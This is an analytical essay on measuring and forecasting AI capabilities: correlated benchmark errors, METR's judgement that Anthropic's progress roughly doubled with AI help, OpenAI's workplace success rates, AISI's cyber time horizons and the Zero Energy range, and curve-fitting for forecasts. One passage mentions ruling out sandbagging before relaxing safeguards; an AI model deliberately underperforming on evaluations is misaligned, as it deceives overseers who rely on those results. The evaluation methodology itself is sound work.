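- **Similar training.** Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, has driven gains in coding and mathematics because a program can check the answers. A developer that trains heavily on such problems will raise many benchmark scores at once, perhaps by more than it raises performance at work.
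- **The same harness.** If it discards the model's notes on long problems, every benchmark with long problems will understate what the model can do.
- **Selective publication.** Suppose a developer runs 20 benchmarks with independent errors of about 5 points and publishes the six most flattering. Those six will be about 5.5 points too high on average, even though nobody has altered a score.

Scores on different benchmarks can correlate even if their errors don't, because a more capable model usually does better on all of them. Evaluators can check whether scores on related benchmarks tend to deviate from an index's predictions in the same direction, but this won't detect an error that affects every benchmark. If every benchmark overstates a model's capability equally, the fitted capability estimate will be too high, and the predictions will still match the scores closely.

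Epoch AI found that three of four capability measures had accelerated, and it attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The three measures are therefore good evidence that reasoning models improved faster at the kinds of task on these tests, but they aren't three separate confirmations that AI is improving faster at everything. For GPT-5.6 Sol, METR fell back on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend, which overlap in much the same way.

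### METR's judgement on Anthropic

METR's report of 5 November 2026 on Anthropic presents a reasoned judgement centred on an index. METR asked whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any change was due to AI doing research, and whether a bottleneck would soon slow progress.

METR worked on this for eleven weeks. Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in his newsletter thezvi, lists the evidence: scores for unreleased models, training compute, the efficiency of training methods, staff numbers, code volumes, spending on AI agents, internal surveys and about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

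The main number comes from AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained on this index at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that capabilities on "well-specified tasks" are improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

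METR was right to make the second range wider than the first, because the confidence interval doesn't account for some sources of uncertainty. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. It also warns that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later speed-up look larger. For example, if the index rose by 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards, the speed-up would be 1.9 times. If a more typical earlier rate were 13 points, it would be only about 1.5 times.

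CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR calls this share uncertain. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. The pace is now 1.9 times the old rate, an increase of 0.9. On that estimate, AI accounts for 0.72 of the increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

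Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote that Anthropic seems to have crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its safety policy. If the threshold requires AI alone to double the pace, a speed-up of 1.7 times falls short. But if the total speed-up is 3 times, the same 80% share gives 2.6 times, which would meet it. The published figures aren't enough to determine whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold.

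Part of the speed-up may have other explanations. Ramez Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, argues that much of it was Anthropic catching up with the frontier. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. Their finding doesn't directly contradict METR's, because training compute is only one input. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, had earlier suggested that Mythos might be a fluke, the result of Anthropic catching up, or the product of an unusually large training run. METR's evidence from later models and on compute makes the fluke and the large run less likely, but it doesn't rule out catching up.

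When a company catches up with the frontier, its gains can look like faster progress at the frontier. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year, a company that starts the year 7 points behind and ends it level has gained 21 points, although the frontier has moved no faster. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) gives OpenAI's rate on its internal version of the ECI as 16.4 points a year since August 2025, which is 1.2 times Epoch's estimate of 14 since late 2024. A doubling of Anthropic's rate therefore doesn't show that the industry's rate has doubled.

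#### The staff estimates

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures in informal Slack polls. Those using the company's most capable internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

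METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because staff had answered with little effort and because one person's productivity isn't the same as the company's pace of progress. If half the time needed to improve a model is spent on work that AI speeds up 12 times, and half on training runs that AI doesn't speed up, progress would be 1/(0.5 + 0.5/12), or about 1.8, times as fast. So a true twelvefold gain for individuals could be compatible with METR's 1.9.

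There are also good reasons to doubt the twelvefold gain. When METR reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey, it criticised the sample size, the wording and the coarse questions, and pointed to its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers. In a 2025 METR trial (abstract in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*), 16 experienced programmers did 246 tasks, with AI randomly allowed or forbidden. They believed AI had cut their time by 20%, but it had increased it by 19%. Those tools are long out of date, so the trial doesn't show how useful AI is now, but people may be no better now at judging their own speed.

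Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, tried to estimate the same quantity from code. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concludes that coding agents more than doubled a researcher's output, under standard economic assumptions and assuming the code is as good and as concise as before. He adds that others at METR disagree, and that Claude checked the mathematics but no second person did.

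METR lists as a key finding that interviews and surveys are "consistent with" a doubling. This adds little, because if a poll result of 12 is consistent with a doubling, it is probably also consistent with speed-ups of 1.3 and 3, and so can't help a reader choose between them.

#### The September system card

Anthropic's own figures were lower. According to thezvi, the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and the card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. The Opus figure is a minimum, so it doesn't conflict with METR's estimate of 1.9. METR explains that its estimate is higher than the Haiku card's because it included newer, unreleased models. Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October.

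The figures 1.5, 1.7 and 1.9 don't show that progress sped up again within weeks, because the first is a minimum and the other two differ in which models they include. All three describe the same company over much the same period, so they aren't independent confirmations.

Including unreleased models makes sense because the question is how fast Anthropic can improve its models, whether or not it releases them. But all the models then have to be dated the same way. If older models were dated by release and newer ones by the end of training, a two-month gap between those dates would make twelve months of gains appear to take ten, and progress would look 20% faster.

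#### The redactions

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Their agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR's findings do depend on it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* adds that the redactions limited how METR could present its more detailed estimates, and that METR's team had some disagreements.

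Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defends them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks that worry METR. He also says that METR reached its conclusions with complete independence, and that he shares many of them.

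The argument about a roadmap is reasonable for training methods, but less convincing for the number of people in a survey or the exact wording of its questions. Readers can't redo METR's weighing of the evidence, so they have to treat its conclusion as expert testimony. METR's record and its willingness to describe the problem count in its favour. An estimate from a second group with the same access would help more, especially if that group wrote it down before seeing METR's.

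### Benchmarks and workplace records

OpenAI's records cover real requests from its researchers. Between March and October 2026, agents' estimated rate of success on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks estimated to take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks estimated to take four to eight hours.

In its September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge success at that stage and left out cases where the outcome was uncertain. Leaving these out probably favours tasks with a clear result, so success on all research work could be lower. People also intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

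The success rate also depends heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those launching them, and 25% of those writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* uses broader categories and reports success rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

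A change in the mix of tasks could therefore raise the overall rate without any change in the models. If researchers moved 20 of every 100 requests from the 25% category to the 79% category, the overall rate would rise by 11 points, nearly half of the 23-point gain. This assumes that the category rates hold for tasks of two to four hours. OpenAI cautions that the mix may explain part of the improvement. The mix may also have hidden some of the improvement, since the September report found that researchers delegated more high-level work as the agents improved.

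#### Naam's comparison

Naam uses these records to argue that benchmark-based horizons are far too long. He estimates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure already includes an allowance for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The horizons he derives from ECI scores are about 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, or 33 and 41 times as long.

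These longer figures are estimates based on a rule of thumb that five ECI points double the 80% horizon. As a rough check, the working week reported for METR's new suite implies an 80% horizon of roughly 4 to 10 hours, which is 15 to 38 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. A ratio of 33 is therefore plausible, though towards the high end, and the gap is large by any of these calculations.

The two kinds of horizon don't measure the same thing, however:

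| | METR's time horizon | OpenAI's records |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | A fixed suite | Whatever researchers choose to delegate |
| Human time | Mostly timed or estimated for skilled people new to the project | Estimated from the request |
| Success | Mostly judged by a program | Judged by an AI classifier |
| Instructions | Complete | Sometimes ambiguous |

Differences in whose working time is measured may account for much of the gap. Naam acknowledges that an expert in the relevant field might do METR's tasks up to ten times faster than the people METR had in mind. If OpenAI's estimates assume such an expert, a 9-hour METR task would count as 53 minutes by OpenAI's measure, and the gap would shrink from a factor of 33 to about 3. Ten is the upper end of the range, so the real correction is probably smaller.

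The horizon estimates in minutes are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time they take humans rises from 2 to 30 minutes, and both of Naam's workplace horizons fall in this range. If real research tasks behave similarly, a small change in the success rate could move the horizon from 9 minutes to 25, so "33 times" is much too exact.

The gap is still real, because unclear requests, unfamiliar tools and results that nobody can check automatically are part of research. For a claim about how much research AI can take over, OpenAI's records are more relevant evidence than a long horizon on tidy tasks.

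#### Whether the gap is growing

Naam's more important claim is that the gap between benchmark and workplace horizons is getting wider. A constant gap would only mean a fixed delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if horizons double every four months, workplace performance would reach today's benchmark level in about 20 months. If workplace horizons grow more slowly than benchmark horizons, the delay keeps getting longer.

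OpenAI's figures allow a rough test. Taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the midpoints of the two groups of tasks (on a scale where each step doubles the time), and drawing METR's type of curve through the two success rates, gives these horizons:

| Month | 2–4 hour tasks | 4–8 hour tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 min | 13 min |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2 h 13 min | 16 min |

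The 80% horizon grew by only about 30% in seven months, which supports Naam. But the 50% horizon grew by a factor of 2.6, doubling about every five months, only a little slower than the four-month doubling time usually given for METR's chart. The agents improved greatly at long tasks, but the curve of success rate against task length became flatter, so the 80% horizon grew much less than the 50% horizon.

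Two success rates give very little data for fitting a curve, and the 80% horizons lie far outside the range of two to eight hours. The changing mix of tasks could also have altered the slope. Still, the calculation shows that the answer depends on the success rate one chooses. The 50% horizon is more useful for work where a failed attempt does little harm and is easy to spot, and the gap at that horizon has grown only slightly. For work that nobody will check closely, the 80% horizon matters more, and Naam's scepticism has better support.

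METR claims a doubling only for well-specified tasks, which is compatible with Naam's argument. Naam acknowledges that the forecasters behind AI 2027, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, had also expected a gap between benchmark and real-world times. He and the forecasters disagree about how large the gap is and whether it will close. Evaluators could learn much more by randomly sampling requests from OpenAI's records, timing both insiders and newcomers on them, and having both an automatic test and the requesting researcher grade the same attempts.

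## Handling a result that departs from the trend

Eventually, a model will score far above or below the trend set by earlier models. The cause may be a fault in the test, chance, or a real change in ability, and evaluators often have to publish before they know which.

### Six checks, in order

| Possible cause | What the data would look like | What to publish meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring or set-up error | Some transcripts show a pass without a real solution, or a route the testers never intended | The score, the fault and the number of tasks it touches |
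| A few tasks | Most of the excess disappears without one group of tasks | Scores with and without that group |
| Leaked answers | The excess is largest on public or older tasks | The score on private tasks alongside the full score |
| Changed harness or budget | Older models also improve in the new set-up | Both models' scores in both set-ups |
| Chance | Fresh runs and fresh tasks fall back towards the trend | The interval, and how many models were tested |
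| Real change in ability | The excess survives the other checks and appears in different tests | The result beside the old trend, with no new rate yet |

Checks for set-up errors come first because these errors can spoil the data that every later check uses. A real change comes last because no single test identifies it, so evaluators have to infer it by ruling out the other explanations. It isn't necessarily the least likely cause, especially when models are improving quickly.

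Suppose the hypothetical developer, whose last model broke into 62 of 100 servers, expects a gain of 24 points a year. Six months later the trend predicts 74%, but the new model scores 91%. The developer reads the transcripts and finds that on four servers a guest account could open the planted file, so those passes weren't break-ins. This explains at most 4 of the 17 extra points, so the developer needs to keep checking what caused the rest.

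The developer then looks at which servers account for the gain. Suppose again that ten software packages have ten servers each. If the old model failed on all twenty servers running two of the packages and the new one broke into all twenty, the scores on the other eight packages are 62 out of 80 (78%) and 71 out of 80 (89%). The gain shrinks from 29 points to 11. The new skill with those two packages could still be dangerous, but it is poor evidence of a general leap. (METR did the same kind of check when it recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the public tasks.)

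The developer can look for leaks by writing new servers after the model's training has ended, and can test the effect of a change in harness or budget by rerunning the old model. AISI ran a similar check in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which matches open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with earlier closed models of similar ability. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task, and using 96 tasks instead of 70, left the matches unchanged.

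### Why record scores tend to be too high

A record is the highest of several noisy measurements, so it is more likely than the others to have benefited from luck. If five models all have a true time horizon of 8 hours, and each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of one doubling, the highest measurement will on average be 1.16 doublings too high, or about 18 hours. With ten models, it would be about 23 hours.

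The bias is smaller when one model really is far ahead, because it would probably have come first without luck. It is also smaller when the models share an error, such as an overestimated task length, because that error shifts all their results together.

Selection can also distort a trend. AISI fits its cyber trend to the most capable models at each date. This is sensible for tracking the frontier, but it means that models are selected partly because their measured results were high by chance. A constant bias would not change the slope, but measurement error usually grows as a test approaches saturation, and the bias grows with it. Suppose that the error rises from 0.25 doublings to 1 over two years, with five equally able models at each date. The bias in the record then grows by 0.87 doublings. A true rise of three doublings in 24 months, or one every 8 months, would appear as 3.87 doublings,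 or one every 6.2 months.

Testing the record-holding model again helps because the second result, unlike the first, was not selected for being high. Evaluators should use new tasks as well as new runs, since tasks that happened to favor the model the first time will favor it again. They should publish the second result as the better estimate of the model's ability.

### Comparing a new point with the trend

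Suppose that a trend predicts a time horizon of 8 hours for a new model, and the measurement comes out at 32. Whether that is surprising depends on what the range around the trend covers:

| What the range covers | Standard deviation | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| The fitted line | 0.2 doublings | 6.1 to 10.5 hours |
| One new model's true horizon | 0.5 doublings | 4.1 to 15.8 hours |
| One new model's measured horizon | 1.1 doublings | 1.8 to 37 hours |

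The first range shows only how precisely the data determine the average. The range for a single measurement is wider because individual models scatter around that average and the measurement adds an error of one doubling (√(0.5² + 1²) is about 1.1). The right comparison for the 32-hour result is this wider prediction interval. The result falls inside it, though far outside the band around the line. If the trend still holds, a gap at least this large in either direction will occur about 7% of the time, so an organisation that tests twenty models a year should expect one or two such gaps.

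The evaluator can combine the trend's prediction with the measurement, weighting each by one over the square of its standard deviation. The calculation counts doublings from one hour, so 8 hours becomes 3 (because 2³ = 8) and 32 hours becomes 5. The prediction has a standard deviation of 0.5, which gives it a weight of 1/0.5² = 4. The measurement has a standard deviation of 1 and therefore a weight of 1.

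combined estimate = (4 × 3 + 1 × 5)/(4 + 1) = 3.4 doublings

The combined estimate is 2^3.4, or about 10.6 hours, so the measurement raises the estimate by a third instead of quadrupling it. The estimate's standard deviation is √(1/5), or 0.45 doublings, which gives a 95% range of about 6 to 19 hours.

#### How the weighting goes wrong

The answer depends heavily on the two standard deviations, and evaluators can easily misjudge both:

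| What is different | Combined estimate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10.6 hours |
| The evaluator mistakenly uses the line's 0.2 for the trend | 8.4 hours |
| The measurement error is really 0.5 doublings | 16 hours |
| The trend may have broken, so its standard deviation is really 2 | 24 hours |

The formula's standard deviation also doesn't depend on how much the two numbers disagree, so it would be 0.45 doublings whether the measurement was 8 hours or 800. When they disagree badly, at least one of the assumptions is probably wrong, and a weighted average can land on a value that neither number supports.

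It is better to report the two possibilities separately, as 10.6 hours if the trend holds and 24 hours if it has broken, with a probability for each. Under the assumptions in the table, if the evaluator had put the chance of a break at 10% beforehand, the single 32-hour measurement would raise it only to about 16%. Four measurements with independent errors, averaging 32 hours, would raise it to about 57%.

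A change in the growth rate is harder to detect than a single large jump. If horizons start doubling every four months and the forecaster still expects eight, the forecast will be one doubling too low after eight months and two too low after sixteen. Giving the old trend four-fifths of the weight leaves four-fifths of that error. A run of misses in the same direction is a sign that the rate has changed. If misses are independent and equally likely on either side, four in a row will all fall above the trend only one time in sixteen.

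### The UK institute's cyber trend

AISI faced this problem in 2026 with its cyber time horizons. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, measured from late 2024. Horizons would grow by a factor of 2.8 a year at the first rate and 5.9 at the second.

These estimates came from only a few models, and the November estimate from even fewer. AISI recalculated the February estimate leaving out each model in turn, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that the estimate did not depend heavily on any one model, but every fit used the same tasks, so the check would not detect an error in them.

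AISI then tested Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which "substantially exceeded" both trends. In May, AISI wrote that it was "too early to tell" whether these models marked a new pace.

Several simpler explanations for the excess are weak. AISI held every model to a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, so a larger budget can't have produced it. AISI's post doesn't discuss leaked answers, but leaks from the task suite wouldn't explain why Mythos Preview also completed two separate simulated networks. CyberScoop reports that on the same day Palo Alto Networks, a security company, published separate findings of an unusually large advance.

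The weakest point is the suite's six longest tasks, which few people have done under timed conditions. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. Both scores depend on these same tasks, so they are not independent confirmations, even though the models come from different companies. If the tasks were unusually easy for AI, both estimated time horizons would be too long.

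A rough calculation suggests that this couldn't account for everything. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Six months of growth would make that 27 minutes at the slower rate and 39 at the faster one. If Mythos Preview's true 80% horizon was 8 hours, it was more than three and a half doublings above even the higher figure. Halving the length of every long task would remove only one of them. (Sonnet 4.5 was somewhat behind the frontier, so the true excess over the trend was smaller.)

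The change is smaller on METR's software tasks, where AISI calculates that adding Mythos Preview shortens the doubling time only from 4.2 months to 4. This is some evidence that the jump was larger in cybersecurity than in software work generally, although one extra point can't much change a trend fitted over a long period.

AISI was therefore right to separate two claims. The models had clearly left the old trend, but nobody could yet know the new rate. Suppose horizons had jumped by two doublings and then resumed doubling every 4.7 months. At first, this would look the same as the start of a trend twice as fast. After another 4.7 months, the two paths would differ by one doubling. A test with enough headroom would show the difference, but the narrow suite couldn't because both models were already near its ceiling.

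#### What later tests found

AISI spent five months building a harder test called Zero Energy, a simulated company network with stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that these two OpenAI models had solved it, while GPT-5.6 Sol never had. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 of its 12, and an infrastructure fault ended the other.

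Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would do this. AISI had also kept raising its forecasts during the year, and CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports its admission that progress still exceeded them. Giving too much weight to an outdated trend would produce repeated underestimates like these.

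The test also had a set-up error. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) quotes AISI's explanation that a misconfigured router let the model fake connections from inside the network, so it could reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the external machines. The error undermines any claim that the models got in from outside. It casts much less doubt on the claim that they could take over the network from an internal starting point, because they still had to find an attack path and build their own tools.

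If Sol ran on the same misconfigured network, the error can't explain why Sol failed and the Astra models succeeded. AISI disclosed the error when it published the result, which was better than hiding the error or withholding the result. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that the next version will test an external and an internal start separately.

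The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* (2026) quotes AISI's advice to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". That advice is fair for the ability the models showed in this network, but not for attacks on real companies, because AISI had turned off a Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation and had no human defenders responding to the attack.

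These results make it much less likely that the April models were an isolated break, but they don't provide a new doubling time, because Zero Energy is a different test from the suite used to measure the trend. An all-or-nothing test can also make steady progress look sudden. If an attack has ten independent steps, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time will complete the attack in about 3% of runs, and one that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete it in about 90%. Astra succeeded in every run and Sol in none, which therefore shows a large difference on this network, but not how many months of ordinary progress that difference represents.

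### Weighing a missed jump against a false alarm

An evaluator who discards a real jump in capability leaves people unprepared for a danger that already exists. Raising an alarm over noise wastes defenders' time, may lead to needless restrictions on useful models, and makes people more likely to ignore the next warning.

The decision depends on the costs as well as the probability. If q is the probability that the jump is real, acting is worthwhile when

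q > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed jump)

If missing a real jump does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, precautions are justified when the probability that the jump is real exceeds 10%. An evaluator may therefore be right to recommend precautions while believing that the result is probably noise.

The evidence needed depends on the response. Rerunning the test and privately warning the developer take little effort, so they are worth doing even if the result is probably wrong. Delaying a release is more disruptive and needs better evidence. After Zero Energy, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and take unmanageable old systems offline. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh of the NCSC acknowledged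 that none of this advice was new and said the results weren't proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Most of these measures would be useful even if the models were less capable than the test indicated, although disconnecting old systems can be expensive.

Waiting for certainty also leaves defenders less time to prepare. In July, AISI estimated that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier in cybersecurity. Once an open-weight model is public, its developer can't withdraw it or stop people from removing its safeguards. If that gap holds for the newer models, three months spent confirming a jump would use up 43% to 75% of defenders' preparation time.

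If evaluators announce every high score as a possible turning point, selection alone guarantees frequent false alarms. They can limit the damage by publishing the checks they have already done and the result that would lead them to withdraw the warning. They can also state their uncertainty, as AISI did in November. In a letter to the prime minister, AISI warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, but described itself as "highly uncertain" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026).

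### Treating high and low outliers differently

Unexpectedly high and unexpectedly low scores need the same checks for faulty scoring. A verified high score supports a stronger conclusion, however, because it shows that the model has at least that much capability, whereas a model that scores low may be capable of more. For example, GPT-5.5's one imperfect result on AISI's long tasks came from the token cap, and the model solved that task every time without the cap.

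A single low score is a weak reason to relax safeguards. The safety judgement should stay close to what the trend predicted until evaluators have ruled out poor elicitation, refusals and sandbagging.

This asymmetry biases the trend if it affects which results evaluators record. Suppose they rerun only the models that score below expectations and keep the better result, leaving unexpectedly high scores unchecked. If each measurement has an independent error of one doubling, the recorded horizons will be about 0.48 doublings too long on average, or about 40%.

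Evaluators can keep separate records for the capability trend and the safety judgement. For the trend, they should give every model the same harness, budget and number of attempts, and keep a low result unless they find a fault that would also disqualify a high one. For the safety judgement, they should use the strongest verified performance from any set-up, including extra attempts at tasks the model first failed.

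## Forecasting capabilities from a fitted trend

An evaluator with a consistent record of past results can fit a curve to them and extend it to a future date. The evaluator has to decide what to predict, what to predict it from, which curve to use and which models to include, and these decisions can easily change the forecast by a factor of five.

### The target and the resolution rule

A forecast that models "will soon be able to hack company networks" is so vague that it can hardly turn out false. The hypothetical developer might instead predict that by the end of 2027, a publicly available model will break into at least 90 of the 100 servers in version 2 of the developer's task set, with one attempt and two million tokens per server. The forecast also needs a resolution rule, set in advance, for deciding whether it came true. The rule should specify who will run the test, how they will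 treat cheating, and what will happen if someone finds faulty tasks or withdraws the benchmark. When OpenAI stopped reporting its score on SWE-bench Verified, anyone who had predicted its 2027 score lost the result they needed to check their forecast.

The version of a test matters because models can improve at different rates on different versions. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compared seven models that METR had measured on both its original suite and Time Horizon 1.1. Each doubling on the old suite corresponded to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval: 1.02 to 1.39). A forecast of tenfold growth on the old suite would mean about sixteenfold growth on the new one, with a range of roughly tenfold to twenty-fivefold. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% difference between the two scales would take about 31 models tested on both.

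"80% success on month-long tasks" can mean 80% success on a month-long task of average difficulty for that length, or on one picked at random from all month-long tasks. The second is a harder standard, because at an 80% success rate, unusually hard tasks lower a model's average more than unusually easy ones raise it. A blog post, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, fits a statistical model to METR's data and, assuming exponential growth, puts this milestone in February 2029 on the first reading and October 2030 on the second. A statistician who works with METR replied that a similar model had given much longer horizons on the second reading, so the size of the gap is in dispute.

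### Choosing a predictor

Most public forecasts fit the trend to models' release dates, because they are widely known. The date is a proxy for the causes of progress, such as growing budgets and better algorithms, so the trend will continue to predict the same pace of progress even if budgets stop growing.

Training compute is closer to a cause, but outsiders rarely know it for the models they most want to forecast. Of the 62 systems in Costa's record, only seven have both a compute estimate and a METR time horizon. Nineteen of the 27 closed systems have no compute estimate, including every one released in 2026, and none of the 35 open-weight systems has a METR horizon. Costa selected the 62 systems and doesn't present them as a census. The gaps depend on which companies choose to disclose, so a trend fitted to those seven may not hold for the rest.

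A capability index summarises many scores, so it is steadier than any one of them. But a forecaster has to predict the index from the date before predicting a score from the index. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units a year on their index, and extended this trend to an index value of around 4.4 in October 2028. Under their formula for converting capability into METR's time horizons, that rate doubles the horizon every 4.1 months, and a value of 4.4 corresponds to about 1,900 hours, or nearly a working year. The formula was never tested on horizons anywhere near that long. Ho and colleagues call their extrapolation naive because it ignores what drives the trend. Progress might slow, or AI might speed it up by helping with research.

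### Why loss is easier to predict than scores

Compute does predict one quantity very well. In its initial training, or pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token of a text. Its loss is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Loss falls smoothly as models grow, and a common formula for it is

L = E + A/s^α + B/t^β

Here s is the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model), t is the number of training tokens, and E is the loss that remains however large s and t are. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs and then use them to predict the loss of a large one.

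OpenAI used this kind of regularity to predict GPT-4's loss in advance. Its 2023 report describes methods with "very predictable behavior across multiple scales" and notes that knowing a model's capabilities before training could improve decisions about safety. Those decisions depend on what a model can do, but the relationship between loss and benchmark scores isn't simple.

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) shows where the link between compute and score weakens in multiple-choice tests. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 10% and the most likely wrong answer 5%, so it picks the right one. A larger model gives them 20% and 25%. Its loss on the right answer is lower, at 1.6 instead of 2.3, but it picks the wrong answer, and the score on the question drops from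 one to zero. To predict the score, a forecaster has to know how the probability of each wrong answer changes with compute, as well as that of the right one.

Schaeffer and colleagues measured how closely compute tracks performance across five families of models and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, compute had a correlation above 0.75 with the log probability of the right answer for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the listed answers and rescaled those probabilities to add up to one, the share fell to 40%. Marking the model's choice right or wrong weakened the correlation further, and using the Brier score, which gives partial credit for probabilities, didn't restore it. The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and the study covers only multiple-choice questions, so it explains one reason benchmark scores are hard to predict from compute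 but gives little evidence about long tasks such as breaking into a server.

*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examines 46 tasks from an earlier study to see how often scores follow a predictable trend as loss falls. Scores improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of the tasks (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or were too noisy to show a clear trend.

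The set-up could also change the type of trend. CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, improved cleanly in one study and went up and down in another that trained on some of the same text. One study's models covered too narrow a range of losses to show the trend on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Measuring the loss on different text could even reverse which training data looked better. A clean trend on one task therefore doesn't guarantee one on the next, and Lourie and colleagues advise checking each case. They also say that better methods may make these predictions more reliable.

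Newer work partly explains the reversals. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a 2025 result by Mayilvahanan and colleagues that loss corresponds to capability as long as the pretraining data stays the same, even when the model's size, design or way of splitting text into tokens changes. The result helps a developer predict its next model from smaller ones trained on the same data. It helps much less with comparing companies, which train on different data and keep it secret. The result also covers only pretraining, while much of the recent progress has come from later stages.

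Averages over many benchmarks are easier to predict than single benchmark scores. Schaeffer and colleagues cite earlier research that found clearer trends after combining dozens of tests, and this is the main argument for forecasting with an index. An index helps safety forecasters less than others, because a capability threshold usually concerns one dangerous skill, and single skills are the hardest to predict.

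### Choosing a curve

Benchmark scores cannot exceed 100%, so a rising straight line fitted to them eventually predicts impossible scores. The hypothetical developer's forecast that its model would reach the 90% cutoff in 14 months came from a line through 38% and 62%, which passes 100% after 19 months. An S-shaped curve through the same two points reaches 90% after 21 months, seven months later than the line, even though both fit the data perfectly.

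An S-curve also needs a ceiling, and 100% may be too high. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified implies that a model without leaked answers could score only about 84%. In that case, a curve that levels off at 100% will overpredict scores near the top, even if it was accurate at lower scores.

Time horizons have no such ceiling, and forecasters usually assume they grow exponentially, with each doubling taking the same amount of time. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, lets doublings become easier or harder through a parameter, d, that sets how hard each one is relative to the one before. Growth is exponential if d is 1, faster than exponential if d is below 1, and slower than exponential if d is above 1.

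A simplified version shows how much this matters. If the first doubling takes four months and each one takes d times as long as the previous one, the time needed is:

| d | 4 doublings | 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | 14 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 16 months | 40 months |
| 1.08 | 18 months | 58 months |

After four doublings, the paths are about two months apart. That gap is too small to detect when new models arrive every month or two and each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two. After ten doublings, the paths are a year or more apart. If d is 0.92, the horizon would become infinite after 50 months.

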